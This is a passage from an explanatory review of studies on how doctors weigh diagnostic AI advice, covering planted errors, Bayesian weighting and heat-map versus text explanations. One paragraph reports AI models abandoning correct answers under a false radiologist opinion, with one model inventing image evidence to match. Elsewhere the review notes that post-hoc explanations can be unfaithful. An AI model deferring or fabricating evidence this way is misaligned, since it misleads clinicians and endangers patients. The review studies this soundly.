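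Real software falls on both sides of this limit. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of screening studies, gives sensitivities of 83% to 92% at one threshold and 77% to 88% at a stricter one. The software therefore missed between 8% and 17% of cancers in the first case and between 12% and 23% in the second. The limit itself moves a good deal with the assumptions:

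| Gain on marked cancers (points) | Loss on missed cancers (points) | Software helps while it misses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 5.9% of cancers |
| 5 | 32 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 32 | 23.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 33.3% |

The 32-point loss comes from ten readers and 14 deliberately chosen cancers, so the loss in a clinic could be very different. The gain is uncertain too. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, AI raised radiologists' average sensitivity from 74.6% to 79.2% on breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. That average includes any cancers the software missed, so the gain on the cancers it marked may have been larger than 4.6 points.

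The sum also assumes one doctor working beside the software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied software that read first, followed by a radiologist who made the final decision. The second reader added much less to the software's reading than to a colleague's. Alone, the software and the human first readers had almost the same sensitivity, 83.6% and 84.3%, but after the second reading, sensitivity was 85.2% when the software had gone first and 90.7% when a human had.

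A company can lower the share of cancers its software misses by having it mark more regions. Taib and colleagues want companies to prioritize missing fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks, but they advise against doing this by adding marks. Readers in their study took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Adding marks would also make each one less likely to be a cancer, which gives doctors a good reason to take marks less seriously.

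### Advice from a colleague or a machine

Doctors may follow an AI's wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or because they tend to follow advice from any source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these two explanations. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but about half of the doctors were told that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. Both sources were described as performing on a par with experts. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong, and these were picked at random for each doctor.

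That random assignment removes a weakness of Dratsch and colleagues' design, because some doctors saw correct advice and others saw wrong advice on the same X-rays. Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, and the label made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much, so a doctor's stated opinion of AI may be a poor guide to how much she relies on it.

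About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", but the figures are weak evidence for two types of doctor. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close to the observed 28% for each. None of the measured traits, including experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would be susceptible.

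The wrong diagnoses in the advice came with plausible but false supporting findings, so doctors who agreed did not have to invent a reason. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice led doctors to look for features that fitted it, but did not test this. Doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. Many seem to have felt some doubt without acting on it. A checking procedure could therefore include a second look when a doctor's confidence is low.

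The scoring measured agreement with the advice more than diagnostic accuracy. A doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis received full credit even if her alternative was also wrong, and a doctor who accepted every diagnosis would have scored six out of eight.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A chatbot presents its diagnosis in fluent text with a supporting argument, and a doctor can choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in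 three of the six cases.

Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a score that covered the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. Doctors who saw recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 29 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read a planted error was probably larger.

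The trial shows that a course on AI is not enough to protect doctors from wrong advice, but it can't show whether the course helps, because every doctor had taken it. Every doctor also received recommendations, so the gap again combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a different trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If correct advice added as little in the Pakistani trial, most of the gap there came from the harm of wrong advice, but the two trials had different doctors and cases. The group that ran the Pakistani trial later tested a behavioural nudge on 72 trained physicians.

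### When experts disagree about the right answer

In all these experiments, the researchers must know which advice was wrong. Taib and colleagues could use tissue tests or three years of follow-up, but many conditions have no such test. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of answer key can matter. Its participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so the results are weak evidence of how doctors behave, but the problem with the answer key would be the same for doctors.

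The students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session they gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and a heat map, and could change their answer. The X-rays and their labels came from a public database. The AI was deliberately mediocre, and its answers matched 35 of the 50 labels.

Judged by those labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Seeing its answer led them to correct 184 mistakes and abandon 59 correct answers. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels and found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the uncertain X-rays, where the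 AI's answers had moved students towards the database's label.

The share of answers in which students accepted a wrong output fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when the panel's grades were used as the answer key. About half of that fall came from leaving out the uncertain X-rays and half from changing labels. The type of error also depended on the answer key. With the uncertain X-rays left out, every wrong output that students accepted was a missed case of arthritis. When the researchers counted the uncertain knees as healthy, 247 of the 354 wrong outputs they accepted were false alarms.

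The panel's members often disagreed, so their grades are not necessarily better than the database's. But a doctor who rejects the AI's answer on a borderline image may be right according to one set of grades and wrong according to another. This matters more for the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which used BI-RADS categories as the correct answers, than for experiments that count proven cancers.

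### From the experiment to the clinic

The experiments contain far more wrong advice than a clinic would see, and they compare it with different things.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Half of the cancers | Other readers without CAD |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 diagnoses | Correct advice on the same X-rays |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 categories | Correct advice on other mammograms |
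| Pesapane's study | 30% of categories | The same radiologists without AI |
| The ChatGPT trial | 3 of 6 cases | Unaltered advice |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 mammograms | The same readers without AI, always first |
| Baltay and colleagues | 15 of 50 X-rays, by the database's labels | The same students without AI |

The experiments' high error rates make it impossible to infer directly how many patients would be harmed in practice. Partly for this reason, Sánchez treats the results of Dratsch, Taib and the ChatGPT trial as signals that need confirmation. But frequent errors do not necessarily make a doctor more likely to accept each one. A doctor who notices several mistakes in an hour may start to check more carefully. Research on complacency would predict that her attention drifts more in a clinic, where the software is wrong much less often. Doctors could therefore accept a larger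 share of the errors in practice than in the experiments.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones in where they occur. Researchers can put a wrong category on any mammogram, including one that a radiologist would find easy, while real software tends to miss tumours that are hard to see, which doctors may miss too. Studies by Taib et al. and Alberdi et al. used real outputs and had people read the same cases unaided to account for their difficulty. Planted errors give researchers more control, but they require deception, and telling radiologists that a system performs well gives them a reason to defer to it.

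No patient depended on the answers in these experiments, so doctors may take less care than usual, especially online. Participants in Gaube and colleagues' online experiment were told that its eight cases would take 10 to 15 minutes. Doctors may also take more care than usual because they know that researchers are watching. Moving the same examinations from ordinary screening to a test where half the cases were cancers changed specificity by 31 points, and adding AI changed it by 19. This suggests that the setting can matter more than the AI.

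These experiments provide much more data on whether doctors changed their answers than on the reasons they would give. Roy and colleagues collected reasons before and after false advice, but from AI models rather than doctors. Each model answered a question about a medical image and explained its answer, then received a false finding and answered again. When the finding was presented as a radiologist's opinion, the most advanced model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. In one of these cases, the model first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed. After receiving the false finding, it reported that the dome shape was gone and cited this as evidence from the image.

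## How radiologists weigh the AI's reading against their own

Experiments with planted errors count how often doctors follow wrong advice. These counts can't show whether doctors trust software too much overall, because a doctor who is right to defer to it will still sometimes follow a mistake. Researchers also have to measure how far the advice moves a doctor's opinion and compare that with how far it should have moved it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also counted some of its evidence twice.

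### The experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's output, the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used no clinical history. Its output was a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy, along with 50 example X-rays and its output for each.

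For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (which involves the heart or the centre of the chest).

Agarwal and colleagues used three experimental designs because each has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice, so memory could not affect their answers. But this design doesn't show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a given patient. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In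 the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, so the second look, as well as the AI, could have changed their minds.

In this experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. They read every case with the clinical history, and a condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

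### Good advice without an average benefit

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking cases with a condition above cases without it, and most radiologists would have matched the experts more closely by copying it. They did pay attention to it, since seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the experts' verdict by 4%.

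The AI's average effect on accuracy was close to zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability that a condition was present, but less accurate than they were without it when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

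The radiologists must have been combining the AI's reading with their own incorrectly, because unhelpful advice alone can't explain these losses. A radiologist who knew how uninformative a middling probability was could have given it little weight and done no worse than without it.

### A model with two weights

To describe the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that works with odds. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each source a weight:

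log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × log(odds from one's own reading)

The posterior odds are the radiologist's odds after seeing the AI's output. If she combines the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio reflects only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In this model, automation neglect means that she underweights the AI relative to her own reading (*b* is smaller than *d*), and automation bias means that she overweights it (*b* is larger than *d*).

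The second possible mistake, signal dependence neglect, affects the likelihood ratio itself. The radiologist treats the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both readings come from the same image and the same shadow may have influenced both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a closely related error, correlation neglect, as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration.

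Agarwal and colleagues estimated three versions of the model, using the two designs in which radiologists read the same patient with and without the AI. The version in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted the data best by a wide margin. Its estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. With a *b* of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4.

Automation neglect by itself, with *d* equal to 1, never makes a decision worse. The radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI changes her decision only when it should change. But if she ignores the overlap, she can move too far or even in the wrong direction.

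Middling AI probabilities did harm partly because radiologists moved their own estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, this is evidence of disease, because it is double the usual probability. But suppose that the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the image and put the chance at 60%. The AI's 30% is based on the same image, shadow included, so it should probably reassure her. If she treats it as separate evidence, she becomes more suspicious instead, and under the estimated weights her probability rises to about 64%. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered it.

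Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' unaided readings by how ignoring the overlap would change them. It would move 22.5% of readings in the wrong direction, and for these the AI increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. It would move 25.1% in the right direction without overshooting, and for these the AI reduced the error by 9.5 points. It would move the remaining 52.4% in the right direction but too far, and for these the AI increased the error by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out, as they did in the average result.

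### How a sceptical reader can move too far

An invented case shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease, and she recommends follow-up when the chance is at least 40%. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 4 taken alone, but only 1.5 given what she has already seen. The odds of disease should therefore rise from 0.43 to 0.64, a probability of 39%, so she should not recommend follow-up.

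Suppose she gives her own reading its full weight (*d* = 1) and the AI's a weight of only 0.4, but ignores the overlap. She then multiplies her odds by 4 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.74, which raises them to 0.75, a probability of 43%. Although she is too sceptical of the AI, ignoring the overlap still moves her too far towards its reading, and she recommends follow-up that the patient doesn't need.

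| Weight on the AI (*b*) | Allows for the overlap | Odds multiplied by | Final probability | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 39% | No |
| 0.4 | Yes | 1.18 | 34% | No |
| 0.4 | No | 1.74 | 43% | Yes |
| 1 | No | 4 | 63% | Yes |

Correcting only one of her mistakes can make her less accurate. If a training course persuaded her to give the AI its full weight but didn't mention the overlap, her estimate would rise from 43% to 63%, further from the correct 39%. If she still double counted the overlap, a weight of about 0.29 would bring her to 39%, because her scepticism would offset the double counting.

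Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that this kind of offsetting is general. In their model, the best level of trust depends on how accurate the AI is and how much of its evidence the person already has. If people ignore this overlap, a more capable AI can make them less accurate. This can happen when the share of the AI's evidence they already have is above 1 − *b*/2, where *b* is the weight they give the AI. The threshold is 50% for someone who gives the AI full weight (*b* = 1) and 80% for someone with a *b* of 0.4.

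People can underweight an AI and still benefit greatly from it when its information overlaps little with their own. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. Participants gave the chatbot's information little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved, yet their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. A chatbot may provide facts that its user has never learned, whereas a radiologist and an imaging program start from the same image.

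### Why the same profession looks both trusting and sceptical

The radiologist who reached 43% would look too trusting in an experiment that counted errors, because the AI's output led her to recommend unnecessary follow-up, which is a commission error. But the weights she gave to the AI's reading and her own show automation neglect.

She could also look too sceptical without changing how she reasons. Suppose the AI detects something in a second patient that she has overlooked, so its likelihood ratio is 4 even after taking her own reading into account. She starts at 20% and should move to 50%. With the same weight of 0.4, she reaches only 30% and fails to recommend follow-up. Researchers who studied only such patients would conclude that radiologists ignore good advice.

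Planted-error experiments also present the advice differently. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could adopt a suggested category outright, whereas CheXpert's users saw a probability and had to decide how far to move towards it. Researchers who plant errors choose cases in which any movement towards the AI is harmful. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.26 would still move towards some wrong answers, and in borderline cases that would be enough to change her decision.

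Agreement rates are hard to interpret in hospitals too. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists rejected 30% of the lung clots that one AI flagged in its first year and 12% in its second. They note that the radiologists may have learned when the AI was right or may have begun to defer to it. The rejection rate doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong.

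### Which radiologists benefit

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI, and the estimated weights varied from person to person. Yu and colleagues looked for predictors of who would benefit in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, using 140 of the radiologists from the first two designs. Of the 136 who answered a survey, 35 specialised in chest imaging and 73 had used AI tools before, according to Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024). Their experience ranged from one to 45 years.

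None of these characteristics reliably predicted who would benefit. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protected radiologists from being misled by wrong categories, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of a real AI, including the help it gave. An experienced radiologist may resist more of the AI's errors but also gain less when it is right.

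Unaided skill was also a poor predictor of how much radiologists benefited from AI. Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on different patients, because a radiologist who has bad luck on the cases she reads without AI will look unskilled, then seem to improve with AI when her luck returns to normal. Measured this way, the link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

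The AI's own errors mattered more. The AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, but increased their error by about 17 points when its probability was more than 80 points off. Such large AI errors were very rare, but the increase suggests that radiologists often failed to recognise badly wrong outputs.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and also measured how well calibrated each one was, meaning how closely her average confidence matched how often she was right. Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were better calibrated than others of equal accuracy, or less accurate than others who were equally well calibrated. This makes sense if, to benefit from the AI, a radiologist needs both room for improvement and some idea of when she is likely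 to be wrong.

The differences were small. A radiologist whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more in accuracy, and one whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 points more. The average gain was also about 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Accuracy was high because Martin included many rare conditions, which radiologists can usually rule out correctly. When he restricted the analysis to a group intended to match the 140 radiologists in the earlier study, neither association was statistically significant. The results also can't show whether teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

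### How firm the estimates are

The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweighted the AI relative to themselves. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 were estimated from the probabilities radiologists reported, without correcting for differences in how people use a probability slider. A radiologist who reports 80% may be right 60% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided reports for this, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted best, but the gap between *b* and *d*, which defines automation neglect, almost disappeared.

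The equation also implies that the same advice shifts people's estimates most when they are near 50% and least when they are almost certain, which may not be true. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied 377 US residents who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants shifted their estimates most when they were almost certain and the AI contradicted them. Two other rules for updating beliefs predicted their answers better than the log-odds equation. However, the participants were not experts, and the AI told them only which answer was more likely. Agarwal and colleagues tested a more flexible version of their equation on the radiologists' data and found that it implied similar decisions.

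The AI beat 78% of the radiologists when the five experts provided the answer key, but only 43% when the key came from the other participants who had clinical histories. A radiologist who did not defer to the AI was therefore not obviously unreasonable. The experts had seen the clinical history, so radiologists who also saw it were more likely to agree with them. Clinical history no longer helped when the key came from participants who had seen only the X-rays. The AI's average effect was small with every key, ranging from a 0.6 percentage point decrease in error to a 1.9 point increase.

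CheXpert dates from 2019 and did not mark the image for the radiologists. A more accurate program might give fewer of the middling probabilities that did harm here. One that marked locations might make the overlap easier to notice, because radiologists could see whether it had marked the same shadow they had noticed. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect with current software. They also give only limited support to Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

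Nobody asked the radiologists to explain their probabilities, so the data can't distinguish rationalisation from justified deference. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open the more basic question of whether radiologists combine the evidence badly or combine it correctly while holding mistaken beliefs about the AI. Only 16% of participants in their closing survey considered the AI inaccurate, so open distrust is unlikely to be the main reason radiologists gave it little weight.

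## Experiments on whether explanations help doctors catch errors

The radiologists who used CheXpert saw a probability without an explanation of where it came from. If software also gave its reasons, doctors might notice when those reasons were bad. In experiments, explanations often raise doctors' accuracy when the software is right. The evidence that they help doctors catch its errors is weaker, and some explanations make wrong advice more convincing.

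### What an explanation describes

The usual explanation in medical imaging is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, measures how strongly the score for a disease responds to each feature the network has extracted from the image, then colours the places where the most influential features appear. In the software that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested in *Fool Me Once?*, the network recorded these features on a grid of seven by seven cells for each X-ray, so the heat map could only show a general area.

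Some programs draw a box instead, or show a similar past case or a typical X-ray of the disease for comparison. Others add a confidence score, which estimates how likely the software's answer is to be correct but gives no reason for it. Language models can write out their reasoning in sentences.

Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that software produces them after the output, and they may not describe how it computed that output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the computation accurately. Kayser and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from correctness, which is whether the explanation's statements about the patient are true, and from plausibility, which is whether people find it convincing. For example, an explanation would be correct and plausible but unfaithful if a text generator described a real mass with an irregular edge in a mammogram that the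 software had flagged because of a label in the corner of the image.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, review the objections to heat maps before answering them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a heat map shows only which area of an image a network used, not how it used it, so a doctor cannot tell whether the network misclassified overlapping tissue as a mass. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks.

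Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but what it includes can still be true. For example, "the score falls if you cover this patch" could be a true and useful statement about a network with millions of parameters.

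A written explanation can reflect the software's computation less closely than a heat map does. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the software first chose a finding, such as pneumonia. A text generator then wrote a rationale for that finding, using the image and what it had learned from real radiology reports. If the software had wrongly chosen pneumonia, the generator would still imitate what a radiologist would write about pneumonia, which is close to what a person does when rationalising.

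Because a language model's earlier sentences can influence its later ones, step-by-step reasoning might avoid this problem, but only if it comes before the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, print an example of the step-by-step explanations they gave to radiologists. Its first sentence gives the diagnosis, a cancer that has spread from the eye, and the supporting findings come afterwards, so those written findings can't have led the model to its answer.

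### Marks that help when the software is right

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some had marks showing where the problem was. The marks raised the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 points, bringing them about level with the radiologists. The radiologists' improvement of 3.4 points was not statistically significant.

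Every suggested diagnosis in this experiment was correct, so anything that made doctors more likely to agree would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The experiment shows that marks can help a non-specialist see or accept a real abnormality, but it can't show whether they help anyone reject a false one.

An experiment published in 2024 used similar X-rays and tested 132 radiologists and 88 other doctors, most of them still in training. They looked at each X-ray and then saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis (a local explanation, which concerns one output). The other group saw a typical X-ray of the same disease, with a note that the AI worked by comparing images with such examples (a global explanation, which concerns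 how the software works in general).

When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, they were right about 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with examples. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of about 75%, roughly what doctors achieved with boxes. Doctors also agreed with the advice more quickly with boxes than with examples, whether it was right or wrong.

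Every participant saw one explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than none. Radiologists on the research team made the boxes and chose the examples for both correct and wrong diagnoses, so the boxes around false findings may have been more convincing than those a real program would draw.

The supposed AI's advice also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers had chosen at random, so it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. When the advice was correct, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and the radiologists only if it was low. This may be partly because the researchers had drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice. Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses did not detectably depend on the explanation or the AI's stated confidence. Asking doctors whether an explanation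 influenced them would therefore be a poor way to measure its effect.

### Explanations of wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from systematically biased software. With ordinary software and explanations, clinicians diagnosed patients 4.4 percentage points more accurately than they did alone, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With biased software, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

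These explanations had revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician might not have realised that a coloured area over the bones meant that the software was using bone density. Even one who did would have learned only that the software had a bad reason for its answer. The answer might still have been right, and she would still have had to diagnose the patient herself.

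The same kind of explanation can be more useful to people who are testing a model before doctors use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining how the model worked showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. Developers who find this out can remove the variable, but a doctor who has only a few minutes to consider one patient's prediction cannot do much with the information.

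Other experiments with heat maps had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when the AI also provided a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. But heat maps helped the six radiologists in Pesapane's experiment resist altered advice. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

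Kayser and colleagues' experiment helps explain the disagreement because it varied both the type of explanation and its quality. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. The software suggested one finding for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

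Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. The text was most misleading when it contained a lot of correct information. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than without an explanation.

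Many lung diseases look alike, so a wrong diagnosis can easily come with correct information. In one of the researchers' examples, the software wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. A reader who finds that each statement matches the image may also accept the diagnosis, even though the same observations would fit another disease.

Text with a heat map worked best when the explanation and the suggestion were either both good or both bad. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. When a heat map's quality did not match the suggestion's, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than without it. Doctors at work can't choose to look only at the helpful explanations, because they would need to know what is wrong with the patient to tell which ones are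 helpful.

On average, participants ranked the text explanations first. They thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the researchers had made all the versions equally accurate. A hospital that chose software based on which explanations its doctors liked could therefore choose the kind that leads them to accept more errors.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

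Spitzer and colleagues report a much more favourable result for written reasoning. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short answer.

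The paper attributes this to radiologists being better able to check the advice, but its figures on how often they followed the advice give little support for that when compared with those for the short answer. The ranges below reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
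| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| List of five, judged by its first item | 65% | 75–88% | 20–37% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 70% |

Radiologists overrode wrong advice about as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer. They followed correct advice more often with the step-by-step explanation, which was also right on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the short answer. If the two otherwise got the same cases right, the extra correct case could account for at most 5 points of the 7.2-point difference.

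Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94% with step-by-step explanations, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer. The groups received the most similar advice in this second comparison, but, as the researchers point out, it drops the cases where the type of advice could matter most.

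The length of the advice may also have mattered. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the short answers 63, so even the short answers sometimes gave a brief reason. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over short answers fell to 2.5 points after the researchers adjusted for the length of the advice, the time radiologists took and the length of the radiologists' own answers. This adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, since doctors need time to think about reasons.

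The list of five had a clearer effect. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses. That would explain why radiologists missed correct diagnoses that were not on the list, but it would not explain why they passed over correct diagnoses that were listed second.

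GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by correcting its mistakes. The model was a version from February 2024, so its error rate can't be used to estimate that of current models. How people respond to a page of fluent reasoning may have changed less.

A doctor often knows something the software doesn't, such as what the patient said or how an abdomen felt. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) created this situation by asking 752 online participants to predict which job candidates a company would hire. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had each candidate's education and experience scores. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality score, which mattered more than either of the others.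 The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The personality score raised the accuracy of those decisions by 18.2% with no AI reasoning shown, 16.2% with brief reasoning and 15.0% with extensive reasoning. Participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew what the AI was missing.

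The participants weren't experts, and the hiring decisions followed an artificial formula. A doctor may trust what she knows about a patient more than these participants trusted a personality score. Still, the experiment rules out the explanation that people follow the AI only because they haven't yet formed an opinion or don't realise what information it lacks. It also shows that agreeing with the AI more is sometimes good. In the first 20 rounds, when participants had no extra information and the AI's judgements were better than theirs, those who saw its reasoning did slightly better by following it more.

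### When checking costs less than starting again

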